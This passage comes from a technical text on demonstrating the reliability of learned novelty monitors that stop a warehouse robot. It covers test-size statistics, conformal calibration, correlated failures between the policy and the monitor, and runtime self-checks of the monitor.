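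The rule for hours has the same form. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), so *T* has to be about 3/*λ*. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both versions. A claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, needs 3 million failure-free hours. That would take one robot 342 years of running day and night, or a hundred robots about three and a half years.

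A monitor will pass such a test reliably only if its miss probability is far below what the claim permits. At half the permitted probability it would pass only 22% of the time, and at a tenth it would pass 74% of the time.

### From hours to hazardous novelties

Testers can count hazardous novelties instead of hours. If every miss is dangerous, the permitted miss probability is the permitted failure rate divided by the rate of hazardous novelties. If one hazardous novelty occurs per eight-hour shift, the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour gives a permitted miss probability of 10⁻⁶/0.125, or 8 × 10⁻⁶.

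| Level | Hazardous novelties | Permitted miss probability | Events needed with no miss | Events needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL c | One per 8 hours | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 125,000 | 198,000 |
| PL d | One per 8 hours | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 375,000 | 593,000 |
| PL e | One per 8 hours | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.75 million | 5.93 million |
| PL c | One per 1,000 hours | 3 × 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1,580 |
| PL d | One per 1,000 hours | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,740 |
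| PL e | One per 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,400 |

The last column comes from the probability of at most one miss, e^(−*np*)(1 + *np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is 4.74. Testers have to choose the longer test in advance. If they plan for 3,000 events, see one miss and then extend the test to 4,740, a monitor at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing. They also have to leave the monitor unchanged, because retraining it to recognise the carton it missed creates a new monitor and resets the count to zero.

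Waiting for novelties to occur naturally would take 3 million hours, whether the test needs 375,000 events at one per eight-hour shift or 3,000 events at one per 1,000 hours. Testers can shorten this only by staging the events. At two minutes per staged pick, 3,000 events take 100 hours and 375,000 take about 17 months of work around the clock.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated the same effect for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours and tests lasting a tenth of a second each. The expected test time was 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They added that someone has to judge whether each output is correct, which can take longer than the test.

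The smaller counts in the table need separate evidence that hazardous novelties are rare. An observer who saw none in 3,000 hours could claim with 95% confidence that they occur less than once per 1,000 hours. The observer would have to look for them without relying on the monitor's alarms.

### What the count assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use have exactly the same distribution as those in the test, and they give an example of why a similar distribution is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. If that combination is absent from a customer's operating records but occurs now and then in the new application, the software will fail there despite a perfect history.

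Testers can come reasonably close to this condition for film-wrapped cartons by sampling the warehouse's films, lighting and shelf positions. They cannot do so for hazardous novelties in general, because nobody knows which ones will occur or how often. A test of 375,000 hazards would also consist mostly of variations on a few, because nobody could think of that many different ones. If the monitor detected all of 30 kinds of novelty tested, the rule would support a claim that it misses fewer than about 10% of kinds, provided that the 30 were a random sample of the kinds that will occur.

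Independence is easier to achieve but also easy to overlook. Suppose testers make 3,000 picks from 30 pallets, and the monitor either detects every carton on a pallet or misses every one. They then have only 30 independent results, too few to support a claim of 10⁻³. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a similar example from driving, where a sudden change in conditions can cause several mistakes in a row. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

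Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how an assessor's justified confidence changes when the assessor is not sure that results are independent. Confidence rises with each success at first, but after a long enough run without failures it starts to fall and eventually approaches zero. This happens because such a long run may mean only that conditions have stayed favourable. The same could apply to a monitor that has worked for a year in a warehouse with one packaging supplier.

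The software must also stay the same during and after the test, including the policy if the monitor uses the policy's features. A manufacturer that retrains every month could never finish a 17-month test.

Finally, the testers have to recognise every miss. If they notice only half, a test without observed misses has to be twice as long to support the same claim. Misses are hard to notice in service because the monitor is silent and the arm may still pick the carton safely. Detections can also be hard to count, because when the monitor stops the arm, nobody sees what would have happened without the stop. If the testers count stops for harmless changes as detected hazards, they inflate *n*. Salako and Muhammad suggest using logged data to reconstruct what would have happened, but note that the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction.

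Simulation can solve much of this. At ten seconds per simulated pick, a hundred computers could run 375,000 events in about ten hours, so the developers could repeat the test after every retraining. They could draw each scene independently, and the simulator would record every fallen carton. But simulation cannot show which novelties a real warehouse will receive. The feature network may also respond differently to simulated film than to real film. If simulated film is much easier to recognise, the 375,000 detections would be little evidence of how well the monitor works in the warehouse.

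### The debate about very reliable software

Engineers argued about these limits long before learned monitors existed, mainly over aircraft software required to meet a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate such a low rate statistically. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, they calculated that 10,000 copies of a system would have to run for 114 years before one failure would be expected.

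Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that testers have found and fixed. In one program, the testers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. A warehouse team that adds every missed carton to the training data would face the same difficulty, because the common kinds of packaging would appear first and the remaining kinds would take longer and longer to appear.

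Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief. For an observer with no prior knowledge, after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

With weak prior beliefs, a system that has run for some period without failure has only a 50% chance of doing so for the same length of time again. A warehouse operator who wanted 95% confidence in the next 2,000 hours, or about a year of single shifts, would need 38,000 hours of failure-free history. Stronger prior beliefs reduce the hours needed, but they require their own evidence. A good development process does not provide enough evidence. If a company's method has succeeded in all eight earlier projects, the same reasoning gives an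 expected probability of 90% that it will succeed in the ninth.

Others thought testing could still be useful. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepted that test results fall short of what avionics needs. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, he showed that engineers can still bound the expected number of accidents by accounting for outside protection and the correction of faults found in service. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He thought engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

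In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and described two groups that had drawn opposite lessons. Some practitioners rejected failure probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Others defended certification without these probabilities on the grounds that demonstrating them was infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a probabilistic argument is useful even when it shows that there are few grounds for confidence. They also denied having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, because what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. Strigini (2025) repeated at a workshop that formalising a claim may show that it is outlandish, while a more modest version might be provable.

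Machinery standards require less extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli classed failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as moderate reliability, and PL d lies within that range. A large fleet could accumulate the 3 million hours of testing, so the required test time alone does not rule out a rated monitor. The unknown distribution of novelties is a more serious obstacle, because testing more robots for longer does not remove it.

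### Proven in use

A manufacturer with a large fleet might try to use the fleet's operating history directly. IEC 61508 allows a "proven in use" argument, in which past operation replaces some of the evidence about how a product was developed. An annex to Part 7 of the 2010 edition gives initial guidelines for applying the statistics to existing software. Ladkin and Littlewood call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and report that many developers just want to "put in the numbers".

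They describe a client that wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times what the rule requires. They still consider the argument implausible, because an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything it has received since it started, and the exact sequences in the logs will hardly ever recur.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, put the failure-free hours needed at 3 million for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and say these totals are hard to accumulate. Their SIL 1 figure is ten times the one in Ladkin and Littlewood's table for the upper limit of that level.

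Suppose that 200 warehouse robots each work 5,000 hours a year for three years, and no one reports an accident caused by a missed novelty. These 3 million hours are evidence about the monitor only to the extent that the robots met hazardous novelties, even though the total seems to be enough for PL d. If none of the warehouses used film, the history contains no information about film. Workers may also have failed to report harmless misses, and the manufacturer has probably updated the software several times.

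According to IEC, the annex has new wording, explanations and examples in the third edition. These may prevent some misuse, but they cannot make up for a missing record of demands. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the consultancy Gofore, says the new edition makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms, but how much statistical testing they need remains "quite open".

### Adding evidence from before the test

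Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with earlier evidence without specifying a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence justifies, for example 90% confidence that the miss probability is at most 10⁻⁴. Many prior distributions are compatible with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim.

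Let *a* be the prior confidence that the miss probability is at most *ε*, and let *b* be the larger probability that the manufacturer wants to claim. In the worst case, a good monitor is exactly at *ε* and a bad one is just above *b*. After *n* detections without a miss, the confidence in the claim is at least

*a*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000 (*a* = 0.9, *ε* = 10⁻⁴) needs about 830 detections without a miss to be 95% confident that it is at most one in 1,000 (*b* = 10⁻³). The simple rule requires 3,000. With *a* = 0.5, the number rises to about 3,270, so the prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed. The method therefore helps only an assessor who already has good reason to trust the monitor. Published miss rates of up to 67% on real robots make 90% prior confidence hard to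 justify.

One miss considerably increases the testing needed. The worst case is now a monitor that almost never misses, because the observed miss would be very unlikely with such a monitor. The assessor therefore needs evidence that the miss probability cannot be below some minimum. If that minimum is one in 100,000, the manufacturer needs about 5,400 detections in total instead of 830. Without any minimum, no number of further detections is enough.

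Salako and Muhammad showed that it also matters whether the log distinguishes misses from false alarms. In one of their examples, a safety monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who knows the type of failure may need about a thousand times as many further successes as one who knows only that the monitor failed. The second assessor's seemingly conservative result is too optimistic because it leaves out the possibility that a good monitor almost never fails in that particular way. An assessor using a warehouse log that records only "monitor error" would have the same problem.

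In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated the worst-case probability that software will run without failure for a further period. A warehouse operator might find this figure more useful than a bound on the miss probability, but both depend on prior evidence in the same way.

### A share of the failure budget

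Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose treating a learned component's errors as random dangerous failures. The component would then use up part of the failure budget for its SIL, and missed detections would count in the PFH calculation. In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten, and they split that allowance equally between the hardware and the algorithm. If the warehouse monitor's designers also split the PD limit equally, the numbers of test events for PL d would double, to 750,000 or 6,000.

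They also show how an engineer might calculate the error rate instead of counting errors. Their example sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement that follows a normal distribution in each group. The engineer estimates the means and spreads from samples, replaces them with the least favourable values in their confidence intervals, and allows for the chance that the intervals miss the true values.

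This method might require only a few dozen measurements if applied to the novelty scores of film-wrapped cartons. But a miss probability of 8 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a threshold 4.3 standard deviations below the mean score, and a few dozen cartons cannot show whether the distribution is still normal that far out. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the engineer knows the true model.

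They advise using AI where it needs no SIL, or checking its dangerous decisions with a simple conventional system that has the necessary SIL. The warehouse monitor was supposed to be that system, so the advice helps only if the monitor's designers replace the learned detector with something simpler.

### Conformal calibration

Several recent robot monitors come with a statistical guarantee from a method called conformal prediction. It is easy to mistake this for a guarantee on misses. In its simplest form, engineers set the threshold as follows:

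1. They record *M* successful runs inside the domain and keep them out of the monitor's training.
2. They compute the novelty score throughout each run and note its highest value.
3. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate *δ* and sort the *M* highest values from low to high.
4. They set the threshold at the value in position (*M* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up.

With 99 runs and a *δ* of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest value. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% per run. With 20 runs, the threshold is the highest value.

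No step in the procedure uses a scene from outside the domain, so the guarantee cannot limit misses. If the monitor's scores were random numbers unrelated to the camera image, the procedure would still hold false alarms to 5%, but the monitor would miss 95% of hazardous runs.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses the highest score per run in this way, and its guarantee applies to successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* likewise bounds the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a two-armed robot without failure data. They warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or changed surroundings can invalidate even the false-alarm guarantee.

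Other monitors meet the conditions only roughly. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), some test runs come from tasks that the calibration runs don't cover, so exchangeability holds approximately. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the small correction for the number of runs, so it treats its error level as approximate.

To bound misses, engineers have to calibrate on hazardous scenes. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver warning system and a robot gripper. For the warehouse, engineers would stage *N* hazardous picks and record the highest score in each up to the last moment when stopping would still help. To miss at most a fraction *ε* of hazardous picks, they would rank these scores from lowest to highest, set the threshold at the score in position *ε*(*N* + 1), rounded down, and stop the robot whenever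 a score reaches it. A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 staged picks, 10⁻³ requires 999, and 8 × 10⁻⁶ requires 124,999.

These numbers are about a third of those from the failure-free rule because the guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over all the sets of picks the engineers might have collected. With 19 picks and a target of 5%, the threshold they obtain has a 38% chance of missing more than 5%. Luo and colleagues point out that 30 detections out of 30 would not prove a 5% miss rate with high confidence; the failure-free rule requires 59. They also note that misses may be correlated. Such correlation matters little to a driver who rarely meets danger, but more to a company with a large fleet.

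A low threshold also reduces working time. If one of the 999 film-wrapped cartons scores almost the same as ordinary cartons, the threshold has to go below its score, and the robot may keep stopping for ordinary cartons. Luo and colleagues kept false alarms below 1% in many of their tests, but only with scores that separated safe and unsafe situations well.

The guarantee applies only to hazards exchangeable with those in the calibration set, so calibrating on 999 picks with film gives no guarantee for string-tied cartons.

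## Whether the monitor fails together with the policy it watches

A missed detection hurts nobody if the policy handles the unfamiliar carton correctly. The danger arises when the policy errs and the monitor raises no alarm, and a test that counts only the monitor's misses does not measure how often this happens.

### The miss rate that matters

Two components fail independently if knowing that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has. For the policy and the monitor, the probability that both fail in a novel situation is always

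P(error and miss) = P(error) × P(miss | error).

The last factor is the conditional miss probability, the share of the policy's errors that the monitor misses. Engineers may replace it with the average miss rate only if the monitor and the policy fail independently.

Suppose the policy errs in 1% of novel situations, and the monitor misses 5% of all novel situations but 40% of those in which the policy errs. In 100,000 novel situations, the counts would be as follows.

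| | Alarm | Miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy errs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Policy copes | 94,400 | 4,600 | 99,000 |
| Total | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The joint failure rate is 0.4%, or 400 dangerous cases per 100,000. An engineer who assumed independence would multiply the average failure rates and expect 0.05%, or 50 cases. At one novel situation per eight-hour shift, the true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, which is 500 times the upper limit for PL d. Assuming independence gives about 60 times the limit.

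The average miss rate barely reveals this. If the monitor missed only 50 of the policy's errors, its average miss rate would fall from 5% to 4.65%. A test with 1,000 novel scenes would also contain only about ten policy errors. The usual measure, correlation, makes the association look weak too. It is 0.16 between errors and misses in the table, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always occur together.

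The joint failure rate can also be lower than it would be if the monitor and the policy failed independently. A monitor that missed 20% of harmless novelties but only 1% of the policy's errors would have a poor average miss rate, but the joint failure rate would be 0.01%, a fortieth of the rate in the example.

### What the policy and the monitor share

Components built separately still tend to fail on the same occasions because some situations are harder than others. If one component fails, the situation was probably a hard one, which makes a failure of the second more likely, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain. On the warehouse robot, the policy and the monitor also have four things in common:

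- **The camera.** Clear film reflects little light from some angles. If the film does not show in the picture, neither component can respond to it.
- **The visual encoder**, the network that turns each picture into the feature vector *z*. If it gives two cartons wrapped together nearly the same features as two loose ones, the policy commands an ordinary pick. The novelty score, which the monitor calculates from the same *z*, stays low.
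- **The training set.** A monitor may still recognise film as unfamiliar if the recordings contain none. Bad recordings are worse. If an operator sometimes dragged a second carton along and nobody removed those runs, the policy has learned the mistake and the monitor treats it as normal.
- **The team's idea of what is unusual.** The engineers who listed the carton types probably also chose the test scenes. If none of them thought of film, the test contains none.

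A shared assumption can make separate equipment fail together. Littlewood and Rushby recount how two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe in 2005 because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the fuel pumps, and the aircraft had selected the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what made a computer healthy, and this mistake affected both the pumping and the warning.

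### Independence in the standards

When a system performs both safety and non-safety functions, clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-2 requires developers to treat all of it as safety-related unless they can show that the two kinds of function are sufficiently independent. Morikawa and Matsubara apply this clause to a learned component and its monitor. If the monitor uses the policy's encoder, the encoder is part of the safety function's chain and needs the same SIL as the rest of the chain. The manufacturer then cannot leave the whole policy unrated by moving the safety requirement to the monitor.

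Engineers usually support such a claim with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they consider what happens when each part fails. They would find the shared camera this way, but they could easily overlook the training set because it is not a part of the robot and does not break.

The common-cause checklist in ISO 13849-1 is scored out of 100, and a pass requires at least 65. The 2015 edition allocates the points as follows.

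| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Physical separation of signal paths | 15 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overpressure and similar | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Failure analysis taken into account in the design | 5 |
| Designers trained to understand common-cause failures | 5 |
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
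| Resistance to temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

Designers use the checklist to compare the channels of one safety function. The policy is not a channel of the stop function, so they never have to score it against the monitor. If they did, and the two ran on separate computers, the pair could earn 75 points without any for diversity or well-tried components. That is enough to pass, even if the monitor and the policy had the same training set and identical copies of the encoder. The checklist does not cover training data, because its only item on training is about the designers.

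This is reasonable for the equipment the committee had in mind, since voltage surges, dust and heat can disable two relays at once. The PFH table is based on a common-cause share of only 2%, but in the example above the monitor misses 40% of the policy's errors.

### When the policy improves

A conventional monitor with its own sensor shares no components with the policy, but its conditional miss probability still depends on which errors the policy makes. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested what happens to such a monitor when developers keep training the controller it watches.

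Researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five successive versions. The monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles with a lidar, a laser sensor that the network did not have, and braked to prevent collisions. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, continuing in each until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same actions and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. They defined the monitor's coverage as the share of these crashes it prevented, which is one minus the conditional miss probability.

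| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Version 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Normal | Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when each drove alone, but 18% more often when the monitor was active. Version 5 had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could also have prevented, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who applied the coverage measured with version 2 to version 5 would have underestimated version 5's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

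Lower coverage does not by itself make a machine more dangerous. Suppose the warehouse policy makes 100 errors a year and the monitor catches 80. If retraining removes 70 of those 80, coverage falls from 80% to 33%, but the number of undetected errors stays at 20. For that number to rise, as it did in the simulation, retraining must also increase the frequency of some errors that the monitor misses.

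Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The car was very immature, crashing every one to four kilometres, and the set-up did not allow false alarms to cause accidents. Every version of the car was also safer with the monitor than without it. But the result means that engineers cannot certify the monitor's coverage once and multiply it by the error rate of each new policy. They have to assess the policy and the monitor together every time they change the policy.

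### Credit for a simple monitor

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the conditional miss probability if the second component is simple enough. Their work began with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably believe it had no design faults.

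Such a component is "possibly perfect". Assessors do not estimate how often it fails, but how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. If *p*A is the probability that the complex component fails on a given occasion and *p*B the probability that the simple one is imperfect, then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

The multiplication is valid here because imperfection is a permanent property of the simple component, so a failure of the complex component on one occasion gives no information about whether the simple one contains a fault. The formula is also conservative, because it counts an imperfect simple component as failing every time the complex one does. If both components were known to fail sometimes, assessors would have to add a term for how much the situations that are difficult for each overlap, and they rarely know its value.

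For a monitor and the system it watches, the corresponding formula is

dangerous failure rate ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*,

where *F* is the rate of dangerous errors by the watched system, *P* the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* the rate of failures caused by anything they share. In the warehouse example, *F* is 0.125 × 0.01, or 1.25 × 10⁻³ per hour. Littlewood and Rushby consider a *P* of 10⁻³ plausible for a simple monitor, which makes the product 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, only just outside the range for PL d. But if a tenth of the policy's errors arise because the shared camera cannot see the film, *M* is 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the product.

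A learned monitor does not qualify for this credit. Evidence for perfection consists of a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests with no failures, since a single failure disproves perfection. A novelty detector is expected to miss some scenes, so *P* is 1 and the formula gives the same bound as having no monitor. The monitor can still be useful, but its value has to be shown with measured conditional miss rates.

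Engineers could perhaps prove that the scoring program is perfect at a narrower task, such as commanding a stop whenever the score exceeds the threshold. But Littlewood and Rushby argue that perfection is the wrong notion for the match between what a monitor measures and the event it is meant to detect, since this match is better on some occasions than on others. They describe an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor worked exactly as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays during the recovery.

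In later work, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the condition slightly, from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference. A detector that misses several percent of failures falls far short of that too.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend guarding AI components with simpler systems, some of which engineers can build conventionally and assure to a high level. They distinguish these "assuredly guarded" systems from those whose guards lack such assurance, and doubt that it is feasible to validate that failures are independent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also advises against using machine learning in the guards, because it may make their behaviour impossible to verify.

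A conventional monitor may still be able to use some learned outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that a safety layer using such outputs keeps its guarantee if they come from functions independent of the one it guards. The proof assumes that the safety layer never fails within its verified domain, and does not cover failures of the independent functions. A rule that keeps the warehouse robot in aisles 1 to 6 could therefore use a learned position estimate, as long as the estimate did not come from the policy's encoder and somebody had assured it separately.

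### The diversity measures in TR 5469

If the monitor has to be learned, its designers can try to keep it from failing when the policy does. The slides by Egawa and Mariani list eight ways to do this, taken from the draft of TR 5469. The examples below apply them to the warehouse.

| Diversity in | Example for the monitor | Shared cause it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Engineers who have not seen the policy team's list of odd scenes | One idea of what is unusual |
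| Labelling rules | A second group decides which recorded picks were good | Bad picks recorded as good |
| Problem formulation | Predict how many cartons will move, instead of scoring novelty | A weakness of one way of posing the task |
| Training data | Recordings from other shifts and buildings | Gaps and errors in one set of recordings |
| Hardware | A different type of computer | Faults in one type of computer |
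| Sensing | A depth sensor, or a force sensor in the gripper | Film that the camera cannot see |
| Self-checks | A different method of checking each output | A flaw in one checking method |
| AI technology | Decision trees that use measured carton sizes | The visual encoder |

The list is for redundant components that do the same job. A policy and a monitor already do different jobs, so a manufacturer could claim diversity of problem formulation without changing anything. That claim would provide little assurance if both components used the same feature vector.

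Some of the measures probably help much more than others. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured the correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.71 when both networks used the same training data, and a different architecture or different starting weights made almost no difference. Separate training data reduced it to 0.58. In another experiment, each network saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the correlation fell to about 0.25. If the policy's errors and the monitor's misses in the warehouse example had a correlation of 0.25, the monitor would miss 59% of the policy's errors.

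The researchers also penalised networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. The networks were simple, the pictures were tiny, and both networks in each pair had the same task, so the figures do not transfer directly to a robot. The order of the methods is still plausible, because a different view contains information that retraining cannot extract from the original picture.

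Using another supplier is weaker evidence of diversity than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI-written software, notes that vendors train on overlapping public data. It cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of AI agents, replacing one model with another reduced the association between failures in all six comparisons, but whether the new model came from the same vendor or a different one made no consistent difference. The study tried only one replacement of each kind. Two visual encoders from different companies may also have learned from many of the same internet pictures.

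A separate monitor may also miss signs that the policy is processing an input unreliably, which a monitor using the policy's own features could detect. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, the monitor that used the policy's features rejected fewer correct results for each error it stopped than the other two did. Designers could use both types, but they would have to accept the false alarms of both.

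Records of separate teams and data sets show only that the developers took measures to make the monitor independent of the policy, not that the measures worked. To find out, testers have to let the policy make its errors. They could disconnect the stop command, fill the cartons with foam and keep people away. They could then stage a wide range of novel picks while both the old and the new monitor record their scores, and compare the share of the policy's errors that each monitor misses. Both thresholds should be set to give the same rate of false alarms. Otherwise, a monitor could appear more independent merely because it raises more alarms.

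Suppose the policy makes 300 errors and the original monitor misses 120. If a version with a depth sensor misses 15, the different sensor has helped. If a version built by a second team from the same recordings misses 117, the second team has made little difference. The testers should also report the results by type of novelty, because the depth sensor may help with film but not with string.

Showing that the conditional miss probability is very low takes much longer. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the policy's errors, testers need about 300 errors without a miss. If the policy errs in 1% of novel situations, they have to stage about 30,000 of them. The same number of situations would show directly, without any claim about independence, that joint failures occur in fewer than one novel situation in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise concluded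 that proving the correlation between redundant networks is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

Testers could collect errors faster by searching for them in simulation, but those errors may differ from the ones the policy makes in the warehouse. Testers would also need a new set after each retraining.

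## Who monitors the monitor

A monitor that passed every test before delivery can later stop protecting people, and nobody may notice because the policy keeps picking cartons. Simple checks reveal most of the ways this can happen, but not a hazard that the monitor's designers never sampled.

### What can go wrong and what can find it

| What goes wrong | Check that can find it | What the check cannot find |
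|---|---|---|
| The monitor's computer stops | Watchdog timer | A program that keeps running but computes wrong scores |
| The camera degrades | Self-test with a fixed pattern | Film that even a healthy camera does not show |
| The threshold no longer suits the site | Comparison of score statistics | Lower scores for novel scenes while familiar ones score as before |
| An update changes the scores | Replay of stored novel frames, version control with revalidation | Novelties that are not in the stored set |
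| The robot meets conditions that the designers never sampled | None of these | – |

A watchdog is a timer that stops the robot unless the monitor's program keeps resetting it. If the program resets it after every frame and the timer runs out after 300 ms, the watchdog stops the robot about a third of a second after the computer crashes. But a program that kept scoring the same frozen frame would also keep resetting the timer. Engineers can prevent this by numbering the frames and allowing a reset only after a new one.

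Designers can test the camera by fixing a small black-and-white pattern to the robot's base and comparing the pattern's sharpness and brightness in the image with stored values. This test detects a dirty lens or a failing image sensor, but a smear at the edge of the lens might blur the shelf while leaving the pattern readable.

The program tests the calculation that follows the camera by feeding a stored frame of film-wrapped cartons through the network and checking that the score exceeds the threshold. Because the weights are fixed, the score should also match the stored result almost exactly. Checking for this match can expose a corrupted weight even if the frame still scores above the threshold. At ten frames a second, running the test every ten seconds replaces 1% of live frames. The test bypasses the camera. The program also has to keep each test alarm from stopping the robot, so engineers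 need to test the stop circuit separately, perhaps whenever the robot parks.

Score statistics can show that a threshold no longer suits the site. Suppose one frame in a thousand scored above a warning level during commissioning, or about 288 frames in an eight-hour shift. If the count rises to 3,000 or falls to 30 after the robot moves to a dimmer warehouse, engineers should recalibrate the monitor. A rise could also come from film-wrapped cartons that score just under the alarm threshold, so this check sometimes helps engineers find a novel object that the monitor missed. However, because most frames show familiar scenes, the count could stay at 288 even if the dim light had lowered the scores of wrapped cartons. Engineers would detect that drop only by putting wrapped cartons in front of the camera at the new site.

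Updates are a particular problem for a monitor that uses the policy's features. Retraining the policy changes what the numbers in *z* represent, so the old mean, covariance and threshold no longer apply. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) similarly warns that when a network learns to produce confidence scores, any change to the model requires a new threshold, which may be impractical for some applications. Version control can at least keep the robot from starting with a new network and an old threshold. Engineers then revalidate the monitor by repeating the detection tests. If the new version detects film in 300 picks out of 300, they can again claim that it misses less than 1% of such picks, but the tests don't reveal other packaging that the old version happened to detect and the new one misses.

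### Silence means stop

Engineers can connect the monitor to the brakes in two ways. If the monitor sends a stop signal when the score is high, a broken cable blocks that signal and the robot keeps moving, as it would in a familiar scene. If the monitor sends permission to move while the score is low, the robot stops whenever the permission fails to arrive. Machinery engineers prefer the permission signal because it turns many dangerous failures into unnecessary stops. The wireless link to the balancing humanoid worked the same way, triggering a stop when messages were missing.

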